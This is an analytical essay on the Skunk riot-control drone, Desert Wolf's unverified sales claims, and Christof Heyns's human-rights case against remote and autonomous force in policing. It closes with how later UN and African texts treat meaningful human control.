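# The Skunk riot-control drone and the argument over remote and robotic force in policing

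## What the Skunk was, and what is known of its sale and use

The Skunk Riot Control Copter is a drone with eight rotors and four paintball guns that the South African company Desert Wolf designed for use against crowds. Desert Wolf unveiled it at IFSEC, a security trade show outside Johannesburg, on 13 May 2014, a date inferred from a report published the next day (DroneLife, 2014). The company marketed it mainly to mining companies. The Skunk became known beyond the trade press partly because Christof Heyns, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, cited it that year when he asked whether unmanned weapons belong in policing at all. It is much less clear how far the Skunk got beyond trade shows. Almost everything published about its buyers comes from Desert Wolf's director, Hennie Kieser, and his figures conflict.

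### Marikana and the design

In August 2012 South African police shot dead 34 striking mineworkers at Marikana, where the company Lonmin mined platinum. Ten other people, including police officers and security guards, died in clashes that week. The shooting was the deadliest action by the security forces since apartheid ended in 1994, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Drones offered to SA mines to ‘prevent another Marikana’* (2014), a reprint of a report in The Guardian.

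Kieser was at the mine that day. By his account in IOL's *Drone to make crowd control safer*, he had been called there urgently to film for the police with the Bateleur, a fixed-wing camera drone that Desert Wolf showed publicly a month later. He told TechCentral in July 2014 that the shooting began about half an hour after his team left. On the way back, he said, he told his wife and co-founder, Henriette, that there had to be a better way to control such a riot. Two years of testing followed. The Kiesers had started out analysing beer for a brewery and then built camping trailers, which led to surveillance trailers for De Beers and, about four years before the Skunk, to drones.

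Kieser told TechCentral that he designed the Skunk to take emotion out of the confrontation between rioters and police. He argued that technology does not fear for its life and so does not make wrong decisions. That argument does not fit the Skunk well, because a person still decided when it fired. The drone removed the danger to that person, so Kieser's real claim must be that someone sitting safely at a screen will shoot less, and with less harmful ammunition, than a frightened officer holding a rifle.

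The Skunk was a large drone whose eight electric motors, with 16-inch propellers, could lift 45 kg, according to text from the company's website that UAS Vision reprinted. A launch report by the trade site defenceWeb, which appears in UAS Vision's *Desert Wolf Unveils Riot Control UAS*, put the payload at 40 kg and the weight of the gun assembly at about 15 kg. The drone's four compressed-air barrels could each fire up to 20 balls a second, and it carried 4,000 balls. At the full rate of 80 balls a second, it would run out in 50 seconds.

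The figure of 80 pepper balls a second does not quite fit Desert Wolf's account of how an operator would use the guns. Each of the four barrels had its own hopper, so that two could fire paint in different colours to mark people for the police while the other two fired pepper balls to stop an advance. That halves the rate to 40 pepper balls a second, and reaching 80 would leave no barrel for paint. Accounts of the colour code also conflict. In the website text that the Mail & Guardian quoted, red paint was for protesters carrying dangerous weapons and blue for vandals, while IOL reported that Kieser assigned blue to the people with weapons and red to "troublemakers". The difference matters because officers would presumably treat a man marked as armed very differently from one marked as a vandal.

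IOL also listed two colour cameras, a thermal camera for night work, strobe lights, loudspeakers and onboard video recording. The operator could receive live pictures from 5 km away and keep full control out to 10 km, with an override link that reached 20 km. The aircraft could return to base and land by itself. IOL gave the price as 480,000 rand. Most other reports gave about 500,000 rand, including the ground station. Vincent (2014), in *'Riot control drone' that shoots plastic bullets with 'real stopping power'*, converted this to £27,500.

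In 2014, Desert Wolf's website advertised "blinding lasers" for communicating with and warning the crowd. *Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (2015), a Remote Control Project study, recorded that by April 2015 the site listed "Bright Eye Safe Lasers" instead. The study, by Michael Crowley, a specialist in riot control weapons at Bradford University, is the most careful source on the Skunk. IOL's specification list, which dates from around the launch, already included "eye-safe pulsating blinding lasers", so the company more likely changed the wording than the hardware. No published test of the lasers confirms this.

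### Where the Skunk falls among weapons

A *less-lethal weapon* is meant to stop or disperse people without killing them, though it can still kill or maim. Makers often call such weapons "non-lethal", as Desert Wolf did. A *remote-controlled weapon* is one that a person aims and fires from a distance, usually through a camera. An *autonomous weapon*, once switched on, selects targets and applies force to them without further human action. The Remote Control Project uses "remote control" more broadly, to include devices that release tear gas automatically when a person triggers them and nobody is watching. The narrower sense is more useful here because the dispute over the Skunk is about what the human operator does.

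The Skunk that Desert Wolf launched was a less-lethal, remote-controlled weapon. One person flew it and another, the payload operator, worked the guns. A camera and a microphone at the ground station recorded both operators, because Kieser thought people are less aggressive when they are monitored. The drone could return and land automatically, but the published specifications include no software for choosing whom to shoot.

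Whether the label "less-lethal" fit the Skunk depended on what a buyer loaded. The same barrels could fire pepper balls or solid plastic balls, and a defenceWeb report reprinted in September 2014 (UAS Vision, 2014) listed the Neopup, a low-recoil 20 mm cannon, as a possible fitting for later versions. With that cannon, the Skunk would be a remote-controlled lethal weapon.

Desert Wolf also advertised that a single operator could fly several Skunks in formation from a ground station it named Pangolin. Five aircraft would have 20 barrels, a combined firing rate of up to 400 balls a second and at least five camera views. The advertising left out who would aim the guns. One person can hardly watch five views and judge each shot, so the guns would have to fire together wherever the formation pointed, more people would have to join the crew, or software would have to do part of the work. The formation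 would be an autonomous weapon only if software picked the targets, and there is no evidence that Desert Wolf had such software. TechCentral reported that the Bateleur could follow a target with its camera once an operator had programmed it, but following someone is very different from deciding to fire at them. The formation claim does show that a weapon can stay formally under human control while the operator pays very little attention to each shot.

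### What Desert Wolf claimed to have sold

Kieser blamed aviation law for the lack of customers at home. *Corporate Communications*, the South African Civil Aviation Authority's list of media statements, dates the announcement of a crackdown on illegal drone flying to 1 April 2014, six weeks before the launch. Offenders risked fines of up to 50,000 rand, up to ten years in prison, or both, according to Geospatial World's *South African Civil Aviation Authority to penalise illegal drone flyers*. The press took this for a new ban. SAnews' *No ban on drones issued* (2014) reported the authority's objection that it had banned nothing, and that existing rules set requirements for every aircraft, which no unmanned aircraft had yet met. For Desert Wolf, the effect was the same as a ban. Kieser complained to TechCentral that he could not legally test his drones or train customers in South Africa,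 and gave this as part of the reason for moving operations to Malta.

So he spoke of buyers elsewhere. The table lists his claims in order, ending with those that Latin Post's *Governments Paying for Weaponized Drones to Control Protesters* relayed from the American outlet Fusion in April 2015 and those he made to defenceWeb that October.

| When | What Kieser or the company claimed | Reported by |
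|---|---|---|
| May 2014 | The first 25 units will soon go to customers in the mining industry and enter service around June or July | UAS Vision |
| June 2014 | An "international mining house" has ordered 25; Kieser may not name it or say where it operates | Mail & Guardian |
| Mid-2014 | About 40 sold or on order, for security, mining and industrial customers in Africa, none of them in South Africa | IOL |
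| July 2014 | A client outside South Africa ordered 25 immediately after the launch | TechCentral |
| September 2014 | Demand is above 1,000 a month; the company can build at most 50 | UAS Vision |
| April 2015 | Five countries, which he may not name, are using the drone; a mining house has bought 25 | Latin Post |
| October 2015 | Desert Wolf is filling orders for about 400, from seven customers, and plans a model that drops grenades | Remote Control Project |

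The figure of 25 units is the most consistent of the reported numbers, but it is also uncertain. Kieser told the BBC in June that the order came in just after the trade show, yet defenceWeb's launch report, written the day after the unveiling, already described 25 units as on their way to more than one mining customer. The headline of Niranjan's (2014) New Statesman article, *South African mining firm is the first to purchase riot control drone*, called the buyer South African, but Kieser had spoken only of an international company, and a month later he placed the client outside South Africa. The Mail & Guardian reported that Desert Wolf said in June it had begun supplying units. None of the later reports gives the number of aircraft delivered.

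The demand claimed in September, a thousand Skunks a month at 500,000 rand each, would have brought in 500 million rand a month, at a time when the company was looking for $200 million from investors to build the factory. Details in the same report suggest that "demand" mostly meant enquiries. A customer in the United Arab Emirates was looking to order a hundred, then four hundred, then five hundred. Algeria and Nigeria were "serious", and the police in Turkey had shown interest. In South Africa, municipal police forces had asked about using the drone at protests over public services, and Lonmin, at whose mine the Marikana killings took place, wanted to be the first customer once the law allowed. All of these details come from Kieser. Desert Wolf also did not intend to sell its next model until it had the new factory. The Remote Control Project, which is usually careful, wrote that the company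 had been making about 50 Skunks a month, but defenceWeb had given 50 as the most it could make.

By April 2015 Kieser was saying that Desert Wolf did not sell in small numbers or to departments that only wanted to experiment. The Remote Control Project cites reports from that month in Newsweek and on the Russian site Sputnik that the company had sent a single Skunk to police in South Africa and Turkey in 2014. If that is true, these were probably samples or demonstrators, and a delivery to South African police is hard to reconcile with Kieser's statements that he could not sell there.

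Turkey is the only country where a deputy raised a possible purchase of the Skunk in parliament. In 2014 Sezgin Tanrıkulu, an opposition deputy, asked the interior minister whether the government had bought the drone, how many it had ordered and why it needed them, according to Mumay, in *Has Turkey purchased ‘aerial riot control vehicle,’ CHP deputy asks*. A World Tribune item that UAS Vision reprinted described scrutiny of the government "over its purchase", treating the purchase as a fact, but its only basis was Tanrıkulu's question. No answer from the minister has come to light.

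The largest claim about actual orders came in October 2015, when Kieser told defenceWeb that Desert Wolf had been building the Skunk in Europe. He also announced an agreement under which an unnamed South American manufacturer would supply smoke, flash-bang and tear gas grenades for a new version, the Skunk GL. Each aircraft would carry up to 48 grenades and drop them over the crowd by parachute.

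### The government's letter, and what came after

Crowley and his colleagues asked the South African government about the Skunk, and its reply of 24 November 2015 is the only publicly known official statement on the drone's sale. Officials of South Africa's non-proliferation council, which oversees the country's duties under the treaty banning chemical weapons, had met Desert Wolf the day before. They concluded that the company built the aircraft and sold them without barrels and without pepper balls or any other payload. The buyer sent the specifications of its own barrels, and Desert Wolf made sure the mounting brackets fitted. The council could not restrict the Skunk's sale because the company supplied no chemicals and the aircraft fell below the thresholds in the international controls on missile and drone exports.

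This is hard to reconcile with eighteen months of advertising, in which Desert Wolf had presented the Skunk as an integrated weapon with a stated rate of fire, a hopper capacity and a colour scheme for the paint. The company told the council's officials that it was a lifting platform with brackets. Each description suited its audience, since a weapon that stops a crowd "in its tracks" appeals to trade show visitors, while a bare aircraft is easier to defend to non-proliferation officials. The letter deserves more weight than the interviews because it came from a government answering a formal inquiry, but it too depends on what the company told officials at a single meeting. The passages that the Remote Control Project published contain no buyers and no numbers. If the letter is accurate, the customer alone would have been responsible for the finished weapon, including any testing of how hard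 and how accurately it hit.

No delivery of a Skunk to a named buyer has been confirmed, nor has any use of one against a crowd. Several outlets reported the Skunk alongside the pepper-spraying drones that police in the Indian city of Lucknow announced in April 2015, but those carried two kilograms and cost £6,400 each, so they were plainly a different aircraft. Secrecy may account for some of the silence, since Kieser cited confidentiality agreements and neither mines nor interior ministries like to publish such purchases. But it would hardly explain why nobody has confirmed seeing any of 400 aircraft, each able to lift 40 kg and made to hover above protests where nearly everyone has a camera. Aviation law could not fully explain the lack of confirmed use in South Africa after May 2015, when the authority announced rules for civilian drones, as Engineering News' *SA promulgates regulations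 for civil remotely piloted aircraft* reported, though those rules did not necessarily allow armed drones. A fair guess is that Desert Wolf built some Skunks and perhaps sold a few, and that most of the large numbers reflected sales it hoped to make.

The company continued in other lines of business. Around 2017 it was demonstrating the Black Hornet, an 18-gram drone from the American camera maker FLIR, to South African police, the state security agency and special forces, according to Mönch's *Police, State Security and Special Forces Show Interest*. Its main contract in those years seems to have been for cooking equipment. In Campbell (2018), *South African company develops new generation field kitchens for army*, Kieser, still managing director, explains the merits of a stainless steel diesel stove. Creamer Media's *Manufacturer supplies stainless steel diesel field stoves to SANDF* (2018)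 also mentions surveillance trailers and a new branch in Zambia aimed at the mines there. Neither article mentions the Skunk, and nothing is known of a Malta factory or a finished Skunk GL.

### The first objections

Critics of the Skunk in June 2014 accepted the company's claims about what it could do. Tim Noonan of the International Trade Union Confederation called it "deeply disturbing and repugnant" and expected any reasonable government to keep battlefield technology away from workers and lawful protesters. James Nichol, the lawyer for the families of the dead Marikana strikers, found it outrageous to scatter people who were entitled to strike, and asked who would decide to fire. Noel Sharkey, who chaired the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, warned that plastic balls fired from the air would maim and kill. He described using pepper spray on a crowd of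 protesters as a form of torture, and wanted an international investigation before anyone used such drones.

Kieser thought the critics were being idiotic, and told The Guardian that anyone who had been at Marikana would rather face the Skunk than live ammunition. He was no doubt right about that, but the comparison holds only where the drone replaces rifles. A mine that owned 25 of the drones could also use them against a strike at which nobody would otherwise have fired a shot, leaving the strikers worse off.

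## Heyns's argument against remote force in policing, premise by premise

Christof Heyns, a law professor at the University of Pretoria, was the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions from 2010 to 2016. The UN Human Rights Council appoints Special Rapporteurs as independent experts, and their reports do not bind states. Heyns had raised autonomous weapons with the council in 2013, mainly as weapons of war. In June 2014, a month after the Skunk's launch, he asked for a wider debate. According to *Discussing Killer Robots at the Human Right Council* (2014), an account by WILPF, the women's peace organisation that arranged the meeting, he described a continuum from lethal battlefield machines to police machines that release tear gas or electric shocks.

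Heyns (2014) set out the argument in *Extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, his August report to the UN General Assembly (A/69/265). Paragraphs 65 to 89 cover less-lethal and unmanned weapons. He used the term "depersonalisation of force" for the growing distance, both physical and in decision-making, between an officer and the person on whom the officer uses force.

Heyns mentions the Skunk in one sentence, in paragraph 80 of his report. He lists it with a drone that fires an 80,000-volt dart, another that can carry a shotgun or grenade launchers, and a German system that releases tear gas automatically. He wrote that the Skunk was designed to control unruly crowds without endangering protesters or security staff, which is almost word for word the caption that IOL ran under a supplied photograph of the drone. He cites a news story by the Russian broadcaster RT for the Skunk, and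 Prison Planet, an American conspiracy site, for the shotgun drone. The report is therefore not evidence of what the Skunk could do, but Heyns needed to show only that companies were offering such systems for sale. In paragraph 85, he gives striking mine workers as his example of people whom an unmanned weapon would degrade. He does not name the Skunk there, but he almost certainly had it in mind.

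Heyns did not number his premises, and one of them appears only in the statement he made when he presented the report that October, which the University of Pretoria's *A drone is not a cop* (2014) reproduces. Put in order, they are:

- Less-lethal weapons can kill, and officers who trust the label may stop asking whether they are using the minimum force (paragraphs 69 to 72).
- Police must consider each person's circumstances and intentions before using force (paragraph 83).
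- An operator at a distance can hardly do that, and an unmanned weapon generally cannot capture anyone or help anyone (paragraph 83 and the October statement).
- A state owes more to people under its protection than to its enemies in war (paragraph 83).
- Force from a machine can be an affront to human dignity (paragraph 85).
- Distance blurs who is responsible when something goes wrong (the October statement).

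On this basis, Heyns called in paragraph 86 for "serious consideration" of whether unmanned systems in law enforcement, autonomous ones in particular, can be lawful weapons at all, whether or not they are meant to kill. He recommended that an expert group study the question. Some of the coverage made him sound more certain. The October statement said that rights and dignity weigh against handing police work to machines if the police lose meaningful control as a result, but UN News' *Growing use of drones in law enforcement may violate human rights* left out that condition. The omission matters for a drone with a human gunner, because the argument against it depends mostly on whether the police lose meaningful control.

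### What less-lethal weapons do to people

Heyns generally welcomed less-lethal weapons and thought that police who have them should use them where appropriate. But he worried that calling a weapon "less lethal" doesn't establish that using it is necessary. Under the rule of minimum force, police may use only as much force as the situation requires. Firing a pepper ball at someone who is already walking away breaks that rule, even if the sting passes quickly.

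Such weapons are known to kill. In *Death, injury and disability from kinetic impact projectiles in crowd-control settings*, Haar, Iacopino and colleagues reviewed the medical literature from 1990 to mid-2017 on rubber and plastic bullets, bean bag rounds and similar projectiles. The 26 studies that met their criteria covered 1,984 injured people, of whom 53 died and 300 were permanently disabled. Of 310 eye injuries, 261 caused permanent blindness.

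Much of this harm came from heavier ammunition than the Skunk's. Haar and colleagues report that rounds containing metal accounted for 237 of the 300 permanent disabilities, while Desert Wolf advertised pepper, dye and solid plastic balls. Light balls can still blind people, however. The review also found that these weapons were inaccurate at longer range, and several studies described hits on bystanders. According to *Risks and regulation of rubber scattershot in Switzerland*, most eye injuries from crowd-control projectiles come from weapons that release several at once. The Skunk was supposed to fire up to 80 balls a second from above, so the head would be the nearest part of the body.

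The injury record for tear gas and pepper spray is milder. Haar, Iacopino and colleagues (2017), in *Health impacts of chemical irritants used for crowd control*, reviewed 31 studies covering 5,131 injured people, of whom two died and 58 suffered permanent disability. About three quarters of the injuries were minor. However, some 3,700 of those people came from a single study of one American poison control system's records, and all of them had been exposed to handheld pepper spray. That study makes the injuries look milder on average. Of the 231 injuries caused by a canister or cartridge striking someone, 63 were severe. A pepper ball carries both the chemical risk and the impact risk, since it has to strike something with enough force to burst.

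Neither review gives the risk to a person standing in a crowd, because both studied injured people and nobody counted those who were unhurt. Newer figures have the same gap. Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, a network of civil liberties groups, counted more than 119,000 people injured by chemical irritants at protests since 2015 (*As Tear Gas Injures More Than 119,000 People*, 2023). For projectiles, they found 2,190 people injured, of whom at least 12 died and 941 were permanently disabled. That is 43% disabled, against 15% in the earlier review. Rubber bullets are unlikely to have become three times as dangerous in a few years. More likely, the percentage is higher because the vast majority of the new cases came from emergency rooms, according to NCJA's *Report counts injuries in thousands from crowd dispersing devices*, and people with bruises mostly do not go there.

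*Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) used police records instead, so its figures include people who were not hurt. The study covered 2,348 incidents at 17 large American agencies between 2015 and 2019. After adjusting for the officer, the civilian and the situation, the researchers predicted hospitalisation or death in 4% of cases with chemical agents, 13% with Tasers (electric stun guns) and 16% with impact weapons. "Chemical agents" mostly meant handheld spray. Projectiles, including tear gas rounds, counted as impact weapons, and a pepper ball presumably would too.

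If those rates carried over to a drone that hit 500 strikers, between 20 and 80 of them would end up in hospital. The rates may not carry over, because about nine in ten of the incidents involved a single person, usually with an officer close by. Still, a weapon that is fairly mild for each person it hits can do a great deal of harm by hitting many people, which the comparison with a rifle obscures.

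### Replacing gunfire or adding force

Kieser answered that pepper balls are better than live ammunition, and Heyns would not have disagreed. In his April 2014 *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions*, Heyns (2014) cited an estimate that police killed 21,000 people worldwide in 2011, about one in 25 of all violent deaths. He accepted that less-lethal weapons can lead police to refrain from using firearms, depending on the weapon and the context. If the Skunk replaced even a small share of police gunfire, it could save many lives and still injure a lot of people.

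It is harder to say whether the drone would mostly replace gunfire or mostly add force, since a drone that puts no guard at risk is easy to send out. *The “Less-Than-Lethal Weapons Effect”* (Ariel, Lawes and colleagues, 2019) tested what happens when police gain a less-lethal weapon, though on street patrols, in a randomised trial with the police of the City of London, the capital's financial district. For a year from June 2016, the researchers assigned a Taser-carrying officer at random to 400 front-line shifts and compared these with 400 shifts without one. Officers with Tasers used force of any kind 48% more often than officers on the Taser-free shifts, and their colleagues without Tasers used it 19% more often. Officers drew a Taser only nine times during the year and fired it twice, according to the University of Cambridge, so nearly all the extra force must have been of other kinds,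 such as restraint, handcuffs or spray.

The researchers suggest a "weapons effect", in which the sight of a weapon makes suspects more aggressive and officers respond more forcefully. Assaults on officers rose from three to six, too few to support a conclusion. Complaints fell from nine to five, which gives no sign that officers were provoking confrontations. Ché Donald of the Police Federation, which represents officers in England and Wales, objected in PoliticsHome's *Federation responds to Cambridge University and City of London Police Taser research* that the City force is small and unusual and had recorded fewer than 6,000 incidents. The force's size is a good reason not to expect the same 48% elsewhere, though it does not invalidate the randomised comparison.

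It is uncertain how much of this applies to drones, and nobody has run a comparable trial on them. Most British officers carry no gun, so the trial measured the effect of adding a weapon where there had been none, as a drone would at a peaceful strike. It could not test whether police with a Taser shoot fewer people. A crowd cannot punch an operator in a control station, which removes one way that provocation leads to force. But people might still throw stones at a machine hovering over them with four barrels, and the operator might treat the stones as a reason to fire.

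Kieser's comparison also leaves out other ways of avoiding gunfire. King's College London's *Police use of force study finds significant reductions through new training* reports a randomised trial in an English force in which conflict management training reduced the use of force without increasing officers' risk of harm. A large and violent strike is much harder to handle than an ordinary arrest, and training alone might not have prevented the shooting at Marikana. But a mine preparing for its next strike has options besides rifles and Skunks.

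### Judging people from a distance

Heyns argued that police have a much stronger duty than soldiers to consider the individual, including that person's intentions. The Geneva Academy's *Defending the Boundary*, a briefing on autonomous weapons, treats this as a duty to "individuate" force. Police crowd control often fails to meet this duty already. An officer who fires a tear gas canister into a street does not assess the intentions of everyone who will breathe the gas, and a marksman with a good camera could in principle be more selective. The duty therefore counts against many ordinary riot weapons as well as the Skunk, and against the Skunk mainly when its guns fire at full rate or when one person flies a whole formation.

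Heyns gave no evidence that a remote operator judges worse. Kieser held the opposite view, that fear causes wrong decisions and the drone removes it. Uotinen's *In the Absence of Mercy*, a master's thesis on the dignity debate, records the same argument for autonomous weapons in war, that there may be fewer casualties without stress and panic. The argument is serious because the operator can wait, zoom in or call a supervisor, while a policeman facing a charge may have two seconds to decide.

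Fear is only one cause of excessive force, though, and it also makes people reluctant to start a fight. In *Crimes of Dispassion*, Renic and Schwarz draw on two twentieth-century critics of technology, Norbert Wiener and Günther Anders, who expected systematic, dispassionate killing to lead to more violence. Their argument applies only partly to policing, because they write about lethal force in war, where the state has a reason to kill efficiently. But their observation that calm people can do a lot of damage when a procedure requires it still applies. An operator ordered to clear a road by noon, for example, may calmly fire 4,000 pepper balls.

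Removing the danger to the officer also removes a legal excuse. A police officer on the ground may fire to save his own life, but an operator several kilometres away can only claim to be protecting somebody else. This fits a principle at the start of Heyns's section on weapons, that technology which helps people moderate and monitor force better brings heavier obligations. By that reasoning, the Skunk's thermal camera, loudspeakers and video recording would count in its favour and leave its operators with fewer excuses for a bad shot.

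Kieser's other safeguard was to film the operators, an idea with some experimental support. The University of Cambridge's *What police wear* outlines the first randomised trial of police body cameras, in Rialto, California. Researchers randomly assigned shifts worked by the town's 54 front-line officers to have cameras on or off, and found less force when the cameras were on. Trials elsewhere have given mixed results. People who face an officer can see a body camera and may behave better themselves, whereas a striker under a Skunk would not know about a camera in the control station. If the mine owned the recording, the operators' employer would decide whether anyone watched it.

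A drone cannot help people by arresting a man with a machete, carrying a woman out of a crush or washing pepper out of someone's eyes. Haar and colleagues found seven studies of projectile injuries in which delays in reaching medical care made the outcome worse. A tear gas launcher cannot give first aid either, and officers can help if they stand behind the drone as they stand behind a water cannon. But the Skunk was marketed as a way to keep security staff away from the crowd, and the further away they are, the longer an injured person waits.

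### What the state owes, and who answers for a mistake

The contrast with war is the premise that critics are least likely to dispute. A government may kill enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, but it may not treat its citizens that way. Heyns inferred that remote-controlled weapons should not count as lawful in policing merely because they are lawful in war. The inference is sound, but it only removes an argument for the weapons and does not show that they are unlawful. The law is also not always stricter in policing than in war. Tear gas is the standard counterexample, since states may use it against rioters but not as a method of warfare.

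The Skunk complicates this argument because Desert Wolf marketed it chiefly to mining companies, which do not have a state's relationship with the people outside their gates. Heyns included private security companies in his concerns, and another part of the same report cites the Inter-American Court of Human Rights, which has held that states must also prevent private individuals from violating the right to life. The state must therefore regulate the mine and its guards, though this duty is harder to enforce than a rule for its own police.

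Responsibility, the theme of the October statement, is a weaker objection to the Skunk than it first appears. The two operators are filmed and every burst is recorded, so it would probably be easier to establish who fired than after a volley from a line of policemen. Assigning blame for an injury would be harder. By Desert Wolf's account to the South African government, buyers fitted their own barrels and ammunition, so a lost eye could be the fault of the gunner, the mine, the ammunition supplier or whoever set the pressure. Heyns suggested that independent experts test each police weapon as a whole system, including ammunition, sights and guidelines, and in realistic conditions such as darkness. If the buyer assembles the weapon, experts can't test the whole system until after the sale.

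### The affront to dignity

Heyns worded the dignity premise cautiously, in terms of how people would see unmanned force. He wrote that it was "likely to be seen in many contexts as adding insult to injury", and that using it on striking miners "could easily be viewed as less than human treatment". In the same paragraph, he moves from autonomous weapons to unmanned systems in general without noting the change, which matters because the arguments about the two are different.

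One of Heyns's premises is that a machine should not decide to hurt a person, because it cannot understand what it is doing and its target has nobody to plead with. This premise does not apply to the Skunk as launched, because a human payload operator decided when to fire. If remoteness alone violated dignity, a rifle shot from 500 metres would too, and its victim would have a much stronger complaint.

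The other argument is about what the act expresses. An employer who sends a drone to spray strikers with pepper and mark them with paint, while his guards stay out of reach, treats a dispute with his workers as something like pest control. This objection can apply whether a remote human operator or a computer controls the drone. But what the act expresses depends on context and on what people are used to. Protesters might come to see drones as they now see water cannon, unpleasant but not especially insulting, and some might prefer a drone to a line of nervous men with shotguns. The police who opened fire at Marikana were there in person, and their presence did not protect anyone's dignity.

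Critics of the dignity argument therefore have a strong case when its defenders use it to rule out a weapon that would save lives. Heyns (2017) considered the hardest version of this objection, in which machines protect life better than people do. He answered that the right to life does not settle everything, and that a person whom a program treats as a mere target loses something even if the program makes fewer mistakes. Reasonable people will differ on whether that loss outweighs a death, and it is easier to agree with Heyns in the abstract than on behalf of someone whose life the weapon would save.

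A narrower version of the argument is easier to defend. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Human Rights Law*, a chapter of a Leiden thesis, accepts that autonomous weapons may be able to comply with the rules of war, but holds that humans should keep the decisions in which complex values conflict. One such decision is whether to break up an illegal but peaceful strike, where the right to assemble competes with the safety of people nearby. This version limits what an operator may delegate but does not rule out operating remotely.

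### When the machine decides

By 2016 Heyns had separated the two cases much more clearly. He concluded that weapons without meaningful human control should have no role in law enforcement. Meaningful human control means that a person understands and decides each use of force closely enough to answer for it, although there is no agreement on exactly what this requires. Heyns thought that where people keep such control, automation could even extend human choice, and that they should then meet a higher standard of responsibility. A remote-controlled Skunk with an attentive gunner could be under meaningful human control. Heyns had also come to regret his earlier term, "lethal autonomous robots", because "lethal" excluded the weapons that police were most likely to buy.

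Most of the replies available to Kieser fail once software picks the targets. A good camera does not help if nobody is looking at the picture, and filming the operators is pointless if they decide nothing. The machine would have no fear, as he wanted, but it would have to tell a man raising a stick from a man raising a placard, and then guess what he meant to do with it. Investigators would have to ask who wrote, tested, bought and switched on the software, rather than who fired. The first dignity argument applies in full here, since no human being has considered the person targeted.

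The automatic tear gas system from Germany is harder to classify than the other items on Heyns's list. It warns people who enter a restricted area and releases gas if they go further. Someone chose the boundary and the dose in advance, and an intruder who hears the warning can turn back, so the device resembles an electric fence more than a robot policeman. Its use does not seem gravely insulting. The objection about judgement still applies, because the system responds in the same way to a burglar, a child who does not understand the warning and a worker running from a fire.

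## What human rights and weapons rules now say about remote and autonomous police force

In his 2014 report, Heyns asked for a UN expert group to study how human rights law applies to less-lethal and unmanned weapons, and he asked states to treat autonomous weapons in war and in policing as one subject. Several useful texts on police weapons followed, though none binds governments. There has been much less progress on treating war and policing together, because the main talks on autonomous weapons are about war.

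In September 2013, eight months before the Skunk's launch, Heyns warned the General Assembly that some states might want armed drones for border patrols, operations against organised crime and crowd control at demonstrations. His predecessor, Philip Alston, had called in 2010 for urgent attention to robotic technology, in warfare and outside it. Both passages appear in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a chapter that collects the Special Rapporteurs' reports. The Skunk gave Heyns an example for an argument he was already making. No later rule is known to mention the drone.

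### The African rule on personal control

The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which oversees the African Charter, issued the plainest rule on the subject in November 2015. Paragraph 31 of its *General Comment No. 3 on the African Charter*, which interprets the right to life, requires law enforcement officials who use advanced technology to remain "personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". They must do so in a way that can respect the rights of each individual as well as the general public.

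The Commission's rule covers pepper balls because it refers to "force", not "lethal force". It also allows remote control, since an officer who aims and fires through a camera is personally in control of the release. Letting software pick the targets would break the rule. But the wording about each individual requires more than an officer firing the weapon, and a Skunk gunner firing at full rate would hardly meet that standard.

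In its paragraph on war, unlike the one on policing, the Commission separated remote control from autonomy. It said armed forces should consider remote-controlled aircraft only if these strengthen the protection of life for the people affected, and that any machine autonomy in choosing human targets or using force should be under meaningful human control. *Africa, The AfCHPR on the interplay between human rights and IHL*, a teaching case for law students by Kebebew, reproduces the paragraph in full. The policing paragraph leaves out the condition on remote control, which is odd because Kieser said his drone would protect the lives of the people below it.

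The rules partly cover mines, because the Commission counts private security staff as law enforcement officials when they have been officially given that task, as some mine guards will have been. States must also hold companies to account for contributing to arbitrary killings, including when companies based on their territory do so abroad. That duty would matter to a South African drone maker with foreign customers, but only after a death had occurred.

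The Charter is a treaty that binds South Africa, but the general comment is not binding. The Commission wrote that the comment created no new standards, which implies that the right to life already required personal control over police force in 2015. That is a strong claim, and a government could dispute it, but it would have to explain what else the right requires when a machine fires at demonstrators.

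The comment's preface thanks Heyns for his contributions but does not identify who wrote paragraph 31. In July 2014, a month before his report, the Commission's working group decided to draft the comment, mainly because of its long-standing work on the death penalty.

### The UN texts, and the return of "lethal"

Maina Kiai was the Special Rapporteur on freedom of assembly when he and Heyns wrote a report on managing assemblies (A/HRC/31/66). They presented it to the Human Rights Council on 9 March 2016, the date on their *Joint Statement* (2016). Heyns had previously asked for a moratorium on autonomous weapons. According to the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, he and Kiai now recommended a ban on those that "require no meaningful human control". They also repeated the African rule on advanced technology almost word for word. Heyns worked on both texts, which were written four months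 apart, and this is strong evidence of influence by the standards of this field. The recommendation also omits the word "lethal". It is advisory, as are all Special Rapporteurs' recommendations.

The Human Rights Committee carries more weight. Its 18 independent experts monitor the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds the states that have joined it. The Committee's general comments are not binding, but courts often follow them. In General Comment 36 (2018), on the right to life, the Committee said that states should not develop or operate autonomous weapons that lack human compassion and judgement, in war or in peace, unless it is established that their use conforms with the right to life and other international law. The Committee thus set a condition for autonomous weapons rather than banning them, and it did not extend that condition to remotely controlled weapons.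 It separately asked for independent testing of less-lethal weapons such as Tasers and rubber bullets, much as Heyns had.

Heyns joined the Committee in 2017 and led the drafting of General Comment 37 (2020), on peaceful assembly. It bans police from using fully autonomous weapons at an assembly where these can apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention. Heyns had come to regret the word "lethal", but perhaps the Committee's 18 members would not have agreed to a ban without it. The ban does not clearly cover a drone that picks its own targets and fires only irritant, whereas the African rule plainly does. A lawyer could still argue that pepper balls sometimes kill, and the Committee's general limits on force at assemblies apply to any weapon.

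Also in 2020, the UN human rights office published guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement. It is the closest thing to a result of Heyns's first request, and the University of Pretoria, where he taught, helped to prepare it. The guidance is not binding, but two of its points count heavily against the Skunk. The first is that firing projectiles from the air or from a height makes hits to the head more likely. The second is that firing several projectiles at once is inaccurate, so police generally cannot do it within the limits of necessity and proportionality. Both points apply to firing four barrels from above a crowd, however careful the gunner is, wherever the operator sits and whoever chooses the target.

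### How much control is meaningful

Human Rights Watch (2016) described meaningful human control as control over the two functions that matter most, selecting a target and firing on it. Heyns called the idea a helpful tool in 2017. It is more useful in hard cases than in easy ones, and the hard case here is a weapon somewhere between the Skunk and a fully autonomous one.

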